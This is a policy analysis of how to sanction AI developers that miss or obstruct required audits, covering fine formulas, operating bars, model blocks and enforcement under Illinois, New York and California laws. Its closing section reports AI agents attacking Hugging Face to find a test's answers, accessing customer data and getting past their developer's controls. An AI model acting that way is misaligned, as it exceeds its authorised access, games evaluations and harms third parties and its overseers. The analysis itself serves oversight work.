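Becker's formula assumes that the offender keeps the gain even after a conviction. If a court also orders the audit, the developer still has to pay the auditor, and the condition becomes p × F > (1 − p) × G. In the example above, the fine then only has to exceed $6 million. But a late audit doesn't remove the whole gain, because the company may have spent two years selling a model that a timely audit would have delayed.

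### What a developer gains

The cost of the audit is the easiest part of G to estimate, and it depends on how thorough the audit is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. An annual compliance audit is probably near the bottom of that scale.

The available figures for audit costs are rough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put them at "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in comments on AI accountability collected by NTIA, a US federal agency. Another group replied that this was modest next to the cost of developing AI. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits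 Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that three researchers did the work in six days and that it covered only seven questions agreed in advance. Even at $5,000 per person per day, their labour would have cost $90,000, much less than the cost of running the AI models that read the logs for them. A compliance audit would need less log reading but many more interviews.

The developer also saves its staff and managers' time, which *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counts as a cost of such a review.

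Avoiding a delay can be worth far more than the fee. Suppose an honest answer to the auditor would force the $50 billion company to rerun a safety test and hold back a new model for a week. If the model would add 5% to revenue, the delay costs about $48 million in sales, though some customers will buy later.

The developer may also gain by preventing an audit from recording its breaches. Suppose executives know that an audit would expose four breaches of the company's framework. Illinois sets maximum fines of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, so the breaches would cost $10 million if a court counted them separately and imposed the maximums. Skipping the audit would cost at most $1 million if it was the company's first violation. The state might still discover the breaches, but it would have lost its best chance of doing so. A drafter should therefore set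 the maximum fine for skipping or obstructing an audit at least as high as the total fines for the breaches that an audit is likely to reveal.

### Four formulas, two developers

The table applies each formula to a missed audit, for the $50 billion company and for one that has just passed the $500 million revenue threshold. It leaves out the other conditions in these texts. For example, SB 1047 generally required harm before its large fines applied, and the EU has no annual audit duty.

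| Formula | $50 billion developer | $500 million developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of $1 million (Illinois, first violation) | $1 million, 0.002% of revenue | $1 million, 0.2% |
| 10% of computing cost, $100 million training run (SB 1047) | $10 million, 0.02% | $10 million, 2% |
| 10% of computing cost, $1 billion training run (SB 1047) | $100 million, 0.2% | $100 million, 20% |
| 3% of worldwide turnover (EU) | $1.5 billion, 3% | $15 million, 3% |
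| $1 million a day for a year (Hawley–Blumenthal bill) | $365 million, 0.73% | $365 million, 73% |

A fixed cap is simple, but relative to revenue it is a hundred times larger for the smaller developer, which takes about seventeen and a half hours to earn $1 million. It also deters companies less as they grow.

A fine based on a share of computing cost rises with a company's spending on its models, so it can be substantial even for a developer that is funded by investors and has little revenue. But only the company knows what it paid, and it could dispute how to treat discounts from a cloud provider or whether failed training runs count. The audit also covers the whole company, so the law would have to specify which training run's cost is used to calculate the fine.

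A maximum set as a share of turnover weighs equally on both developers and needs no updating. (The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million matters only below €500 million in turnover, where 3% comes to less.) But a share of turnover can produce an absurdly high maximum if the law counts affiliates. If a developer belongs to a group with turnover of $400 billion a year, mostly from advertising, 3% is $12 billion. A judge is unlikely to impose that for a missed audit, though a high maximum does no harm if the law sets out how judges should choose a lower figure.

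### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill before the U.S. Congress proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would set a daily fine. The bill would require developers to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but not to hire a private auditor. A developer that stayed out of the programme or withheld material could not deploy its system and would owe "not less than $1,000,000 per day".

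That figure is a minimum, and the bill sets no maximum. The bill also has no revenue threshold, so a startup or a university that trained a system with more than 10^26 operations would face the same minimum daily fine as the largest company, and a judge could not reduce that minimum.

The bill has made little progress. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists its latest action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, the day the senators introduced it. PolicyRisk lists no roll-call votes, but it shows that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, became a cosponsor in March 2026.

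In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into public websites, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November election. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that broader Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled by the end of the month. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse if it hasn't passed by early January 2027.

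### Where each fine stops working

Multiplying a fine by p gives the largest gain it can deter. The table assumes that the court imposes the full amount.

| Fine | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| $3 million (Illinois, later violations) | $300,000 | $1.5 million | $2.7 million |
| $10 million | $1 million | $5 million | $9 million |
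| $15 million (3% for the smaller developer) | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | $13.5 million |
| $100 million | $10 million | $50 million | $90 million |
| $365 million | $36.5 million | $182.5 million | $328.5 million |
| $1.5 billion (3% for the larger developer) | $150 million | $750 million | $1.35 billion |

If a developer that skips an audit has a 50% chance of being fined, the Illinois maximum for a first violation deters it only if the audit would cost less than $500,000. If the audit would cost $1 million or more, the fine would not deter the developer even if the state were certain to collect it. Suppose the larger developer could avoid the week's delay, worth $48 million, by withholding emails from the auditor, and the state had a 10% chance of catching it. Only the fine based on turnover would be large enough to deter it.

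*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes instead that such laws fail when regulators are poor at detecting breaches. It adds a reputational loss, L, to the fine, F, so a company complies when the cost of complying is less than p × (F + L). In its worked example, on India's data protection law, complying costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion rupees and the reputational loss is 1 billion. The company then complies as long as p exceeds about 3%, so the fine is large enough. That fine is 25 times the cost of complying. The Illinois maximum for a first violation is only two and a half times an auditor's bill of $400,000, so without a reputational loss p would have to exceed 40%.

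Becker explains that governments are tempted to rely on large fines because doubling F deters a risk-neutral offender as much as doubling p does and requires no extra investigators. But judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when a punishment seems too harsh, so raising F can lower p. Becker also notes that people with experience of the courts generally think offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. If executives respond the same way, a huge fine that the state almost never collects will deter them less than the table suggests.

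### Counting violations

The rule for counting violations can affect the total fine far more than the cap on each violation does. Suppose a developer with ten covered models goes a year without a required audit, and the law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|
| Each yearly audit | 1 | $1 million |
| Each model left unaudited | 10 | $10 million |
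| Each day without the audit | 365 | $365 million |
| Each model on each day | 3,650 | $3.65 billion |

The Illinois General Assembly gave no rule for counting violations. Each missed yearly audit would most naturally count as one violation, so a developer that skipped three in a row would owe at most $7 million. If each audit would have cost $2 million, the developer would save $6 million by skipping them, so the fines would deter it only if p were above about 86%.

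A developer that is audited but withholds the report could owe more than one that never hires an auditor. If a court counts each failure to publish the two required documents and to send the two required copies to state officials as a separate violation, the maximum fine for the four is $10 million. A developer that skips the audit never receives a report, so the 30-day deadline for these documents never starts and it owes at most $1 million for a first violation. Lawyers for a developer that withheld its report would argue for a lower total because four failures on one day are a single violation, or because none of them is "subsequent" to another.

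The attorney general could try to count each day of a missed audit as a separate violation, but Section 18 of the Act weakens that argument. It lets the agency itself fine a developer $1,000 for each day that the developer fails to file its yearly disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. Since the legislature wrote a daily penalty there, a court would probably conclude that it didn't intend one for audits. Oddly, a developer that files its statement a year late can therefore be fined $365,000, about a third of the maximum for a first missed audit.

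The FRONTIER Act sets the same $1 million maximum as Illinois but applies it per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. For a breach that lasts a year, its maximum fine is 365 times that of Illinois.

A daily fine needs a clear start date. Illinois sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so adding "per day" to its penalty clause would lead to disputes about when to start counting. Daily fines also suit continuing breaches, such as refusing to hand over emails, better than one-time breaches, such as deleting a test log. Lying to the auditor could be treated as either kind, unless the law requires the developer to correct the lie by a fixed date and counts the days from then.

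### The case for modest fines

A missed audit does no harm by itself, and a developer shouldn't be fined $1.5 billion for filing a report a week late. That is a good reason to start with low fines and raise them for deliberate or repeated breaches, as the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have done. It is a weaker reason to set a low maximum, because a maximum mainly limits fines in the worst cases.

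Concern for smaller firms isn't a reason for a low fixed cap on fines either. Audits are a heavier burden on smaller developers because some of the costs don't depend on the audit's scope, but the revenue threshold already exempts most of these developers. Among those still covered, a percentage-based fine is lighter for the smaller ones than any fixed fine large enough to deter the biggest.

Reputation is a better argument. If a missed audit costs the $50 billion company just 0.1% of its sales, it loses $50 million, fifty times the Illinois fine. For a breach that everyone can see, bad publicity may be the main deterrent. It doesn't deter the company from quietly withholding emails, because nobody outside hears of it. A bad audit report can also harm a company's reputation, as *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* acknowledges. If the company expects a damning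 report to cost it $80 million in sales and a missing one to cost $50 million, protecting its reputation is a reason to skip the audit. At a 50% chance of a fine, the fine would have to exceed $60 million to outweigh that $30 million advantage.

Fines might also slow the adoption of useful AI. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), audits and fines raise spending on safety but cut the profits from adopting AI models. The model assumes perfect enforcement, so it can't show how large a fine has to be when officials miss many breaches. In any case, a developer can avoid the fine for skipping an audit, however high the maximum, by having the audit, which costs little compared with $50 billion in revenue.

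Lower fines may still make a bill easier to pass. New York cut its maximum fines by 90% when it amended the RAISE Act, and the Illinois bill passed both houses by large margins. But the evidence is mixed. Fines were not Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, and OpenAI has backed parts of the FRONTIER Act despite its daily fines. A drafter who has to compromise should probably lower the fine for a first, unintentional breach before lowering the maximum for a deliberate one.

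One workable combination would use daily fines for missing audits and a share of revenue for obstruction and lies:

- **Missing audit:** from 30 days after the deadline, up to 1% of the developer's average daily revenue for each day, or up to $50,000 a day if that is more. After 100 days of fines, the larger developer would owe up to about $137 million and the smaller one up to $5 million. At a 50% chance of a fine, these would deter gains of about $68 million and $2.5 million, enough to cover the fee for a basic audit in both cases.
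- **Obstruction or a materially false statement:** up to 3% of annual revenue. At a 10% chance of a fine, the maximum would deter gains of up to $150 million for the larger developer and $1.5 million for the smaller one.

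## Sanctions other than fines

A developer can pay its fine and still skip the audit. It has much less choice if a judge orders the audit or if the law bars it from releasing new models until the audit is done. Governments have already used similar measures against companies that build or use AI, mostly over privacy. None was for a missed audit, but they show which sanctions regulators are willing to use and how long those sanctions last.

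### Court orders

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. In an audit case, the most useful injunctions are narrow, such as an order to hire an auditor by March 1 or to hand over certain emails by Friday. Orders like these do not harm customers. Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court, which can bring further fines or even jail for the people responsible.

SB 1047 would have allowed injunctions for any violation, but the Illinois Act doesn't mention them. Section 30 preserves remedies under other laws, so the attorney general could seek those, but a developer would argue that the legislature had chosen fines. A drafter can avoid this dispute by stating in the law that the attorney general may ask a court to order compliance without proving harm.

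Courts can also stop a business from operating. In a case the FTC brought over an "AI-powered Ecommerce Empire", a federal court temporarily halted the alleged scheme and put it under the control of a receiver, an outsider who runs a company in place of its owners. The scheme sold training programmes and online storefronts, so halting it probably hurt few customers. A judge would be much more reluctant to halt a model that hospitals and software companies use every day.

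### The operating bars in Illinois and New York

From January 1, 2027, section 18 of the Illinois Act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This ban looks like the harshest sanction in any US frontier AI law, although the required statement is little more than a registration form.

The Illinois General Assembly requires the statement to list the developer's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The developer must renew it every year, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners, and must pay a share of the cost of administering the Act. None of the listed information concerns the audit, so a developer that has never hired an auditor can file a complete statement and satisfy section 18 while violating section 10(d).

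The emergency management agency controls the form, so it could ask for the auditor's name and the date of the latest report. This would be worth doing because a false answer would expose the developer to the Act's daily fine of $1,000. But a developer that truthfully answered "none" would still have filed its statement. The agency could reject the statement as incomplete, though a court might hold that power over a form doesn't let the agency make an audit a condition of operating.

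The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) has almost the same wording, but developers renew the statement every two years, and New York does not require audits. New York has already opened registration, with a deadline of January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California's SB 53 does not require such a filing. New York's amended law also lets the state's AI office add reporting requirements that help safety and transparency, according to the New York State Senate. The office could then ask developers for the audit reports they publish in Illinois.

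Neither section gives an official the power to halt a model. The only consequences they set for operating without a statement are the $1,000 a day and any unpaid fees, and the state can impose these only after notice and a hearing. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1,000 in less than a second. The Illinois penalty clause also applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. A court would probably read it as a large developer's frontier model.

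To stop a developer from operating, the attorney general would have to rely on another law. In New York this could be section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business's repeated or persistent illegal acts. The judge might doubt that the legislature wanted such developers shut down, since it set the penalty at $1,000 a day.

A drafter could turn the bar into a real sanction by treating a statement as current only if an auditor has certified that the latest audit is complete. The law would also have to let the agency reject any statement that lacks this certification and let a court enforce the bar. Illinois's yearly renewal would suit an annual audit.

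### Blocking or withdrawing a model

A regulator can also restrict a model that is already on the market. The European Commission has this power under Article 93 of the AI Act, and national regulators have used older laws to similar effect.

Italy's case against OpenAI began on March 30, 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. The country's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that lets such authorities limit or ban the use of personal data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes the Garante had asked for.

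The fine took far longer and failed. In November 2024 the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million. The alleged breaches, listed by the Tribunale di Roma (2026), included failing to report a data breach, training models without first establishing a legal basis and having no system to check users' ages. The court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026. According to PPC Land, the ruling rested almost entirely on one procedural point. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the overall record as one fine, with none surviving.

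The Garante had also accused OpenAI of failing to run a public information campaign that the regulator had ordered in 2023. Once ChatGPT was back online, the company had less reason to meet the remaining conditions quickly. A regulator should therefore make sure that a company has met the important conditions before lifting a block, or keep the power to reimpose the block quickly.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, came closer to obstruction. When the Garante asked how it handled personal data, DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that the app was gone from the stores but that people could still reach the service through its website. The Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) announced an urgent limitation, with immediate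 effect, on the processing of Italian users' data. Romano, writing for the comparative law site Diritti Comparati, explains that the Garante also treated the vague and uncooperative reply as a breach of Article 31 of the GDPR, which requires companies to cooperate with data protection authorities.

The authority counted the refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, which is a useful precedent for an audit law. The order worked less well in practice. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who had already downloaded the app could keep using it and that the website still worked. Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* describes the measure as definitive, so it probably has no set end date, unlike the brief block on ChatGPT.

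Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, in January 2026 after people used it to create sexualised images of real people without their consent. The two countries' communications regulators acted under rules on unlawful online content. Both countries restored access within weeks, after xAI promised new safeguards.

These cases suggest that a block works best on a company that wants to return to the market. OpenAI wanted Italian customers, while DeepSeek denied seeking any. A block does little about a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. It also hurts users, who had no part in the company's decision.

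### Deleting models and data

The FTC has ordered companies to delete models built with data they had no right to use. It first did so in a 2019 case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024). Later settlements required the same of the photo app company Everalbum, WW International (and its subsidiary Kurbo), Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The legal basis is the FTC's power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to a violation.

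The FTC alleged that Everalbum had turned on face recognition for most users without asking and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The order required the company to delete every model it had developed from the users' biometric data within 90 days and imposed reporting duties for 20 years, according to Weil. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reported that the FTC agreed to publish the company's compliance report after an advocacy group asked for it. By January 2022 the company had confirmed the deletion.

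A company may delete a model without being ordered to. In March 2026 the dating site OkCupid settled with the FTC over giving users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, then deleted 3 million photos and the face-recognition models it had trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC could not fine anyone for the violations alleged in that case, which helps explain why it relies on orders.

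Deleting a model is a poor penalty for a missed audit. Deletion is meant to stop a company from profiting from something it took illegally, but a developer that skips its audit may have trained its model lawfully. Deletion also can't be undone, and it could destroy evidence, since nobody can retest a model without its weights. A court that thinks a model is too dangerous for its developer to keep running could instead order the developer to move the weights into sealed storage.

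The FTC can also reverse its own orders. In December 2024 the writing tool company Rytr agreed to an order that banned it from offering any service that generates reviews or testimonials, according to Hogan Lovells. The FTC set the order aside on December 22, 2025. It concluded that the case unduly burdened AI innovation, according to *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* (Ensor and Feldman, 2026). In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said deletions are widely seen as "the more extreme measures", though he kept all options open, Law360 reported. If a sanction depends on an official's discretion, a developer may wait for a new official to take over.

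### Monitors and substitute auditors

A monitor is an outsider who watches a company and reports to a court or regulator, usually at the company's expense. A court can appoint one after a conviction, as in the Princess case, or a company can accept one in a settlement. This has little effect on customers, but the company has to give the monitor access to its offices and files for years.

The FTC's 2023 action against Rite Aid comes closest to punishing a failure like a missed audit. The FTC charged the company with breaking a 2010 order that required it to make sure its suppliers protected personal data, alleging that it had carried out many of its security assessments of suppliers orally, without supporting documents. The main complaint, however, was that Rite Aid's face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned the company from using face recognition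 for surveillance for five years, and required independent assessments of its information security and a yearly certification from its chief executive.

If a developer won't hire an auditor, the most direct remedy is for the state to hire one and bill the developer. This auditor would have stronger powers than one the developer chose, because refusing it access would mean defying the state or the court. The remedy produces the missing audit without taking any product away from customers. However, the agency would have to find a competent firm, and if the developer has already retained the few good ones for other work, the agency may have to accept one with some ties to the industry.

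### Public contracts and safe harbours

A government can also stop buying from a developer. US federal agencies can exclude a company from new contracts, usually for up to three years, if its conduct shows that they can't trust it. A state could make a current audit a condition of every new AI contract, which needs no lawsuit and doesn't affect private customers. Ending purchases also hurts the public bodies that lose a supplier, and officials who depend on the best available model will want to make exceptions. A developer that earns nearly all its money from private customers may not care about losing government contracts.

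A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The federal route in the Illinois Act is one, and New York has a similar one for incident reporting. An audit law could create another by having courts start by presuming that a developer with a current audit had taken reasonable care if someone sued it for harm. A developer that skipped the audit would lose that presumption.

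This sanction is credible because no official has to decide to impose it. But the law must first give audited developers some protection from lawsuits, which would make it harder for people hurt by a model to win in court because of an audit that may have missed the problem. A presumption in the developer's favor that they can overturn with evidence would be fairer than complete immunity, and it should not apply where the audit report described the failure that hurt them.

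### Making executives answer for the audit

A law can require a named officer to certify each year that the audit took place and that the auditor received everything the law entitled it to see. The requirement costs almost nothing and gives the officer a personal reason to check. SB 1047 would have required a similar yearly statement, and Rite Aid had to provide one. The chief executive should sign, because a junior manager may not know what other departments withheld.

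Disqualification goes further by barring a person from a job or a line of business. The finance chief in the Kubient case was barred for three years from running a public company. In January 2026, an FTC order banned the owners of the trucking investment company RivX from offering any business or investment opportunity (Mondaq, 2026). Both cases involved alleged deception for money. Under an AI audit law, a court could reasonably disqualify an executive who ordered staff to forge test records, but not one whose company filed late.

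Personal sanctions on executives hardly affect the model's users and can't be passed on to shareholders. They may deter executives who would treat a $1 million fine as a cost of doing business. But they could also discourage good managers from taking the job of dealing with the auditor, so the law should require proof that the executive acted knowingly or recklessly.

### Publishing the failure

The cheapest sanction to impose is a public notice that a developer has missed its audit. Customers, investors and insurers can draw their own conclusions, and the agency does not need a judge. The main risk is that a mistaken notice harms the developer, so the agency should send it a draft first and allow a few days for a reply.

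Illinois and New York will both publish lists of developers that have filed disclosure statements. Readers of such a list can't tell whether an absent company broke the law or never had to file. Whether it had to file depends on its revenue and on the computing power it used, and a private company may publish neither. The agency should instead list each developer that owes an audit, with the due date, the auditor's name and whether the report has arrived.

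### Why the harshest sanction may deter least

Threatening to make a developer withdraw all its models won't deter violations if its executives think the state will never carry out the threat. The comparison used for fines also applies here, with the developer's loss from the sanction in place of the fine.

A milder sanction can create a larger expected loss if officials are more likely to impose it. Suppose the $50 billion developer would lose about $4.1 billion in sales if it had to withdraw all its products for 30 days, but there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that officials would order this. The expected loss is about $4.1 million. Now suppose the law instead bars the developer from releasing a new model that would add 5% to its revenue. A 30-day delay would cost about $205 million, a twentieth as much, but there might be a 1 in 5 chance that officials would impose it. The expected loss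 is then about $41 million, ten times that of the withdrawal. These probabilities are guesses, and some customers would buy later, but officials are surely more willing to delay a product than to withdraw one that millions of people already use.

A ban on new releases lets existing customers keep using the models they have, and it puts more pressure on the developer as rivals release better models. It works poorly on a company with nothing to release, which is one reason to keep daily fines running alongside it. The ban must allow security fixes, but it should cover major upgrades and heavy internal use of new models. Otherwise, the developer could release its next model as an "update" or use it only inside the company.

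### A sequence of steps

A law can start with mild measures and move to harsher ones only if the developer still refuses. The dates below are for an audit report due on June 30, 2029.

| Date | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| July 2 | Written notice that the report is missing, with a deadline of July 31 | Agency |
| August 1 | Published default; the agency may appoint an auditor at the developer's expense | Agency |
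| September 1 | No new releases until the audit is complete | Automatic, unless the agency or a judge grants a delay |
| January 2030 onwards | Withdrawal of existing models, first from new customers and then from others | Court, after a hearing |

The third step should be automatic because officials find it easier to refuse an extension than to impose a ban. The developer could ask for more time if it had searched publicly for an auditor and found nobody qualified, or if its auditor was late. A judge should be able to hear an appeal within days, since a wrongful delay could cost the company a lot.

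The state should have to prove more than a missing report to force a withdrawal, such as defiance of a court order or serious evidence of danger that the developer won't let anyone check. A developer that forges records or denies its auditor access could face the release ban immediately, since it has already shown that a notice won't help.

Each step should end automatically when the developer does what the law requires. If the auditor signs the report on October 10, the release ban ends that day, even if the report is damning. Otherwise the developer would have a reason to press the auditor for a better result. Whether the findings justify some other sanction is a separate question.

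### Can a developer stop a model quickly?

The main difficulty in withdrawing a model is probably avoiding disruption to its users. Even if a developer could halt a model within a minute, doing so without warning could break a hospital's software in the middle of a shift. An orderly withdrawal therefore needs weeks of notice.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has raised the idea of an AI "kill switch", and a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Throttling means slowing a system down or limiting its use, which would give a court an option between full service and a shutdown. But a law that requires a switch doesn't settle who may order its use and on what grounds.

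### Is it disproportionate?

Developers will object to losing a service over paperwork, and they are right when a report is only a week late. In the sequence above, such a developer gets a letter. The objection is much weaker after six months of refusal, because the missing report would be the only independent evidence that the company keeps its safety promises. Drug law similarly treats a factory's products as adulterated if the owner refuses an inspection.

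A ban on releasing a model in one state could also affect the whole country. Illinois has fewer than 4% of the US population, but a developer might find it simpler to delay a release everywhere than to keep the model out of Illinois. A state that held up a major release would be more likely to face a federal challenge. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the New York and California laws could already be prime targets for one, because a presidential order tells agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Developers might also argue that a model is a form of speech and that a ban on releasing it violates the First Amendment.

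Neither problem affects the early steps much, because a state can publish a developer's default or appoint an auditor without restricting access to any model. A drafter who fears a lawsuit should put those steps in a separate clause that would survive if a court struck down the release ban.

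## Discovering violations and bringing a case

A violation leads to a sanction only if an official learns of it, sues and wins. The Illinois audit duty doesn't start until 2028, so the best evidence on these steps comes from California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its penalties cover nearly the same breaches, except for a missed audit.

### How the state finds out

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions to discover violations. In the law's first year, the state has largely done so.

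| Source of information | What it can reveal | SB 53 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A missing document | An assessment the developer promised but didn't publish | A watchdog group reported missing risk ratings for three OpenAI releases |
| An audit report | Breaches that only internal records show | None, because the law requires no audit |
| An employee | Tests and decisions the company keeps quiet about | No public figures yet |
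| An incident report | Serious harm, or a model deceiving its developer | The attack on Hugging Face didn't have to be reported |
| An outside victim or researcher | What a model did outside the company | Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack |

The audit report is the only source that would arrive every year, whether or not something had gone wrong in public. The others depend on luck, on someone having the courage to come forward, or on the developer's honesty.

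An employee may be the only person who can tell the state that a test never took place. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue a company that violates their rights and recover their legal fees.

Late amendments removed contractors from this protection, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the changes weakened safeguards critics had wanted. An audit law that copied this clause would not protect the auditor's staff, such as a junior auditor who sees a senior colleague suppress a finding, so a drafter should name them explicitly.

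Outsiders can't tell how many tips California has received, because the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models large developers* exempts incident reports and employees' reports from public records requests. According to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, the first official figures should come in 2027, when the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, must start publishing anonymised annual summaries.

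### Two sets of allegations against OpenAI

The first public allegation came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated its cybersecurity risk as "high". The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said that this rating required OpenAI, under its own framework, to add safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. OpenAI appeared not to have added them.

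*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. It had explained its reading of the framework in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the original wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

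SB 53 has no rule for settling disputes over what a developer's unclear promise means. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state, but they also tend to read penalty clauses in favour of the defendant. A developer can therefore benefit from its own bad drafting. An audit law should prevent this by holding the developer to the stricter reading of an unclear promise until it publishes a correction.

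The second set of allegations, from September, looks stronger. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's finding that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under an older internal policy, but the Midas Project says that policy doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied.

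An outsider can see that the published reports omit the tiers, but not whether OpenAI assigned them internally. An auditor could quickly find out by asking for the ratings. If OpenAI did assign them, it kept its promise to rate its models, but the law probably also required it to publish the results, since Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists the results of catastrophic risk assessments among the contents of a transparency report. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it broke its own framework.

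The most the state could recover for three releases is $3 million, or $12 million if a court counted each missing category separately. It appears not to have sought any penalties under SB 53 so far. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If California's general one-year limit on suits over penalties applies, the state has until early February 2027 to sue for a fine over GPT-5.3-Codex.

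### What the attorney general must prove

Suppose the office did sue a developer under SB 53, because executives released a model that scored above the company's own limit on a bioweapons test. Under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the state would have to show that:

1. the company was a large frontier developer, which depends on its revenue and on how much computing power it used
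2. the framework in force at the time contained the limit and applied to this model
3. the model scored above the limit
4. the company released it anyway

The state doesn't have to prove harm or that the developer intended to break its promise, although the severity of the violation affects the fine. If the developer had also told the public that the model passed, the state could seek a penalty for the false statement too, but the developer could defend that statement by arguing that it spoke in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

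The developer holds most of the evidence for the first and third points. An adverse audit report would save an investigator months on these points because it identifies the model, the date and the test. The report might not be enough to win, though, because a court may refuse to accept it as proof of what happened unless the auditor testifies or the state produces the underlying documents. This is another reason to keep working papers. A law could help by treating a signed audit finding as correct unless the developer proves otherwise, but that would be fair only if the developer could respond to the finding before the auditor signed it.

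### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. Under California's AI safety law, developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. But the state said this attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

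The law recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of or tampering with them, that causes death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

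The first three don't apply, because nobody was hurt when OpenAI lost control of its agents and the damage was far below the scale of a catastrophe. The fourth is more debatable, because the agents did get past OpenAI's controls. A lawyer for the state could have argued that a hacking test isn't designed to provoke deception of the developer. OpenAI could have answered that breaking through a barrier isn't deception, and that the attack didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe.

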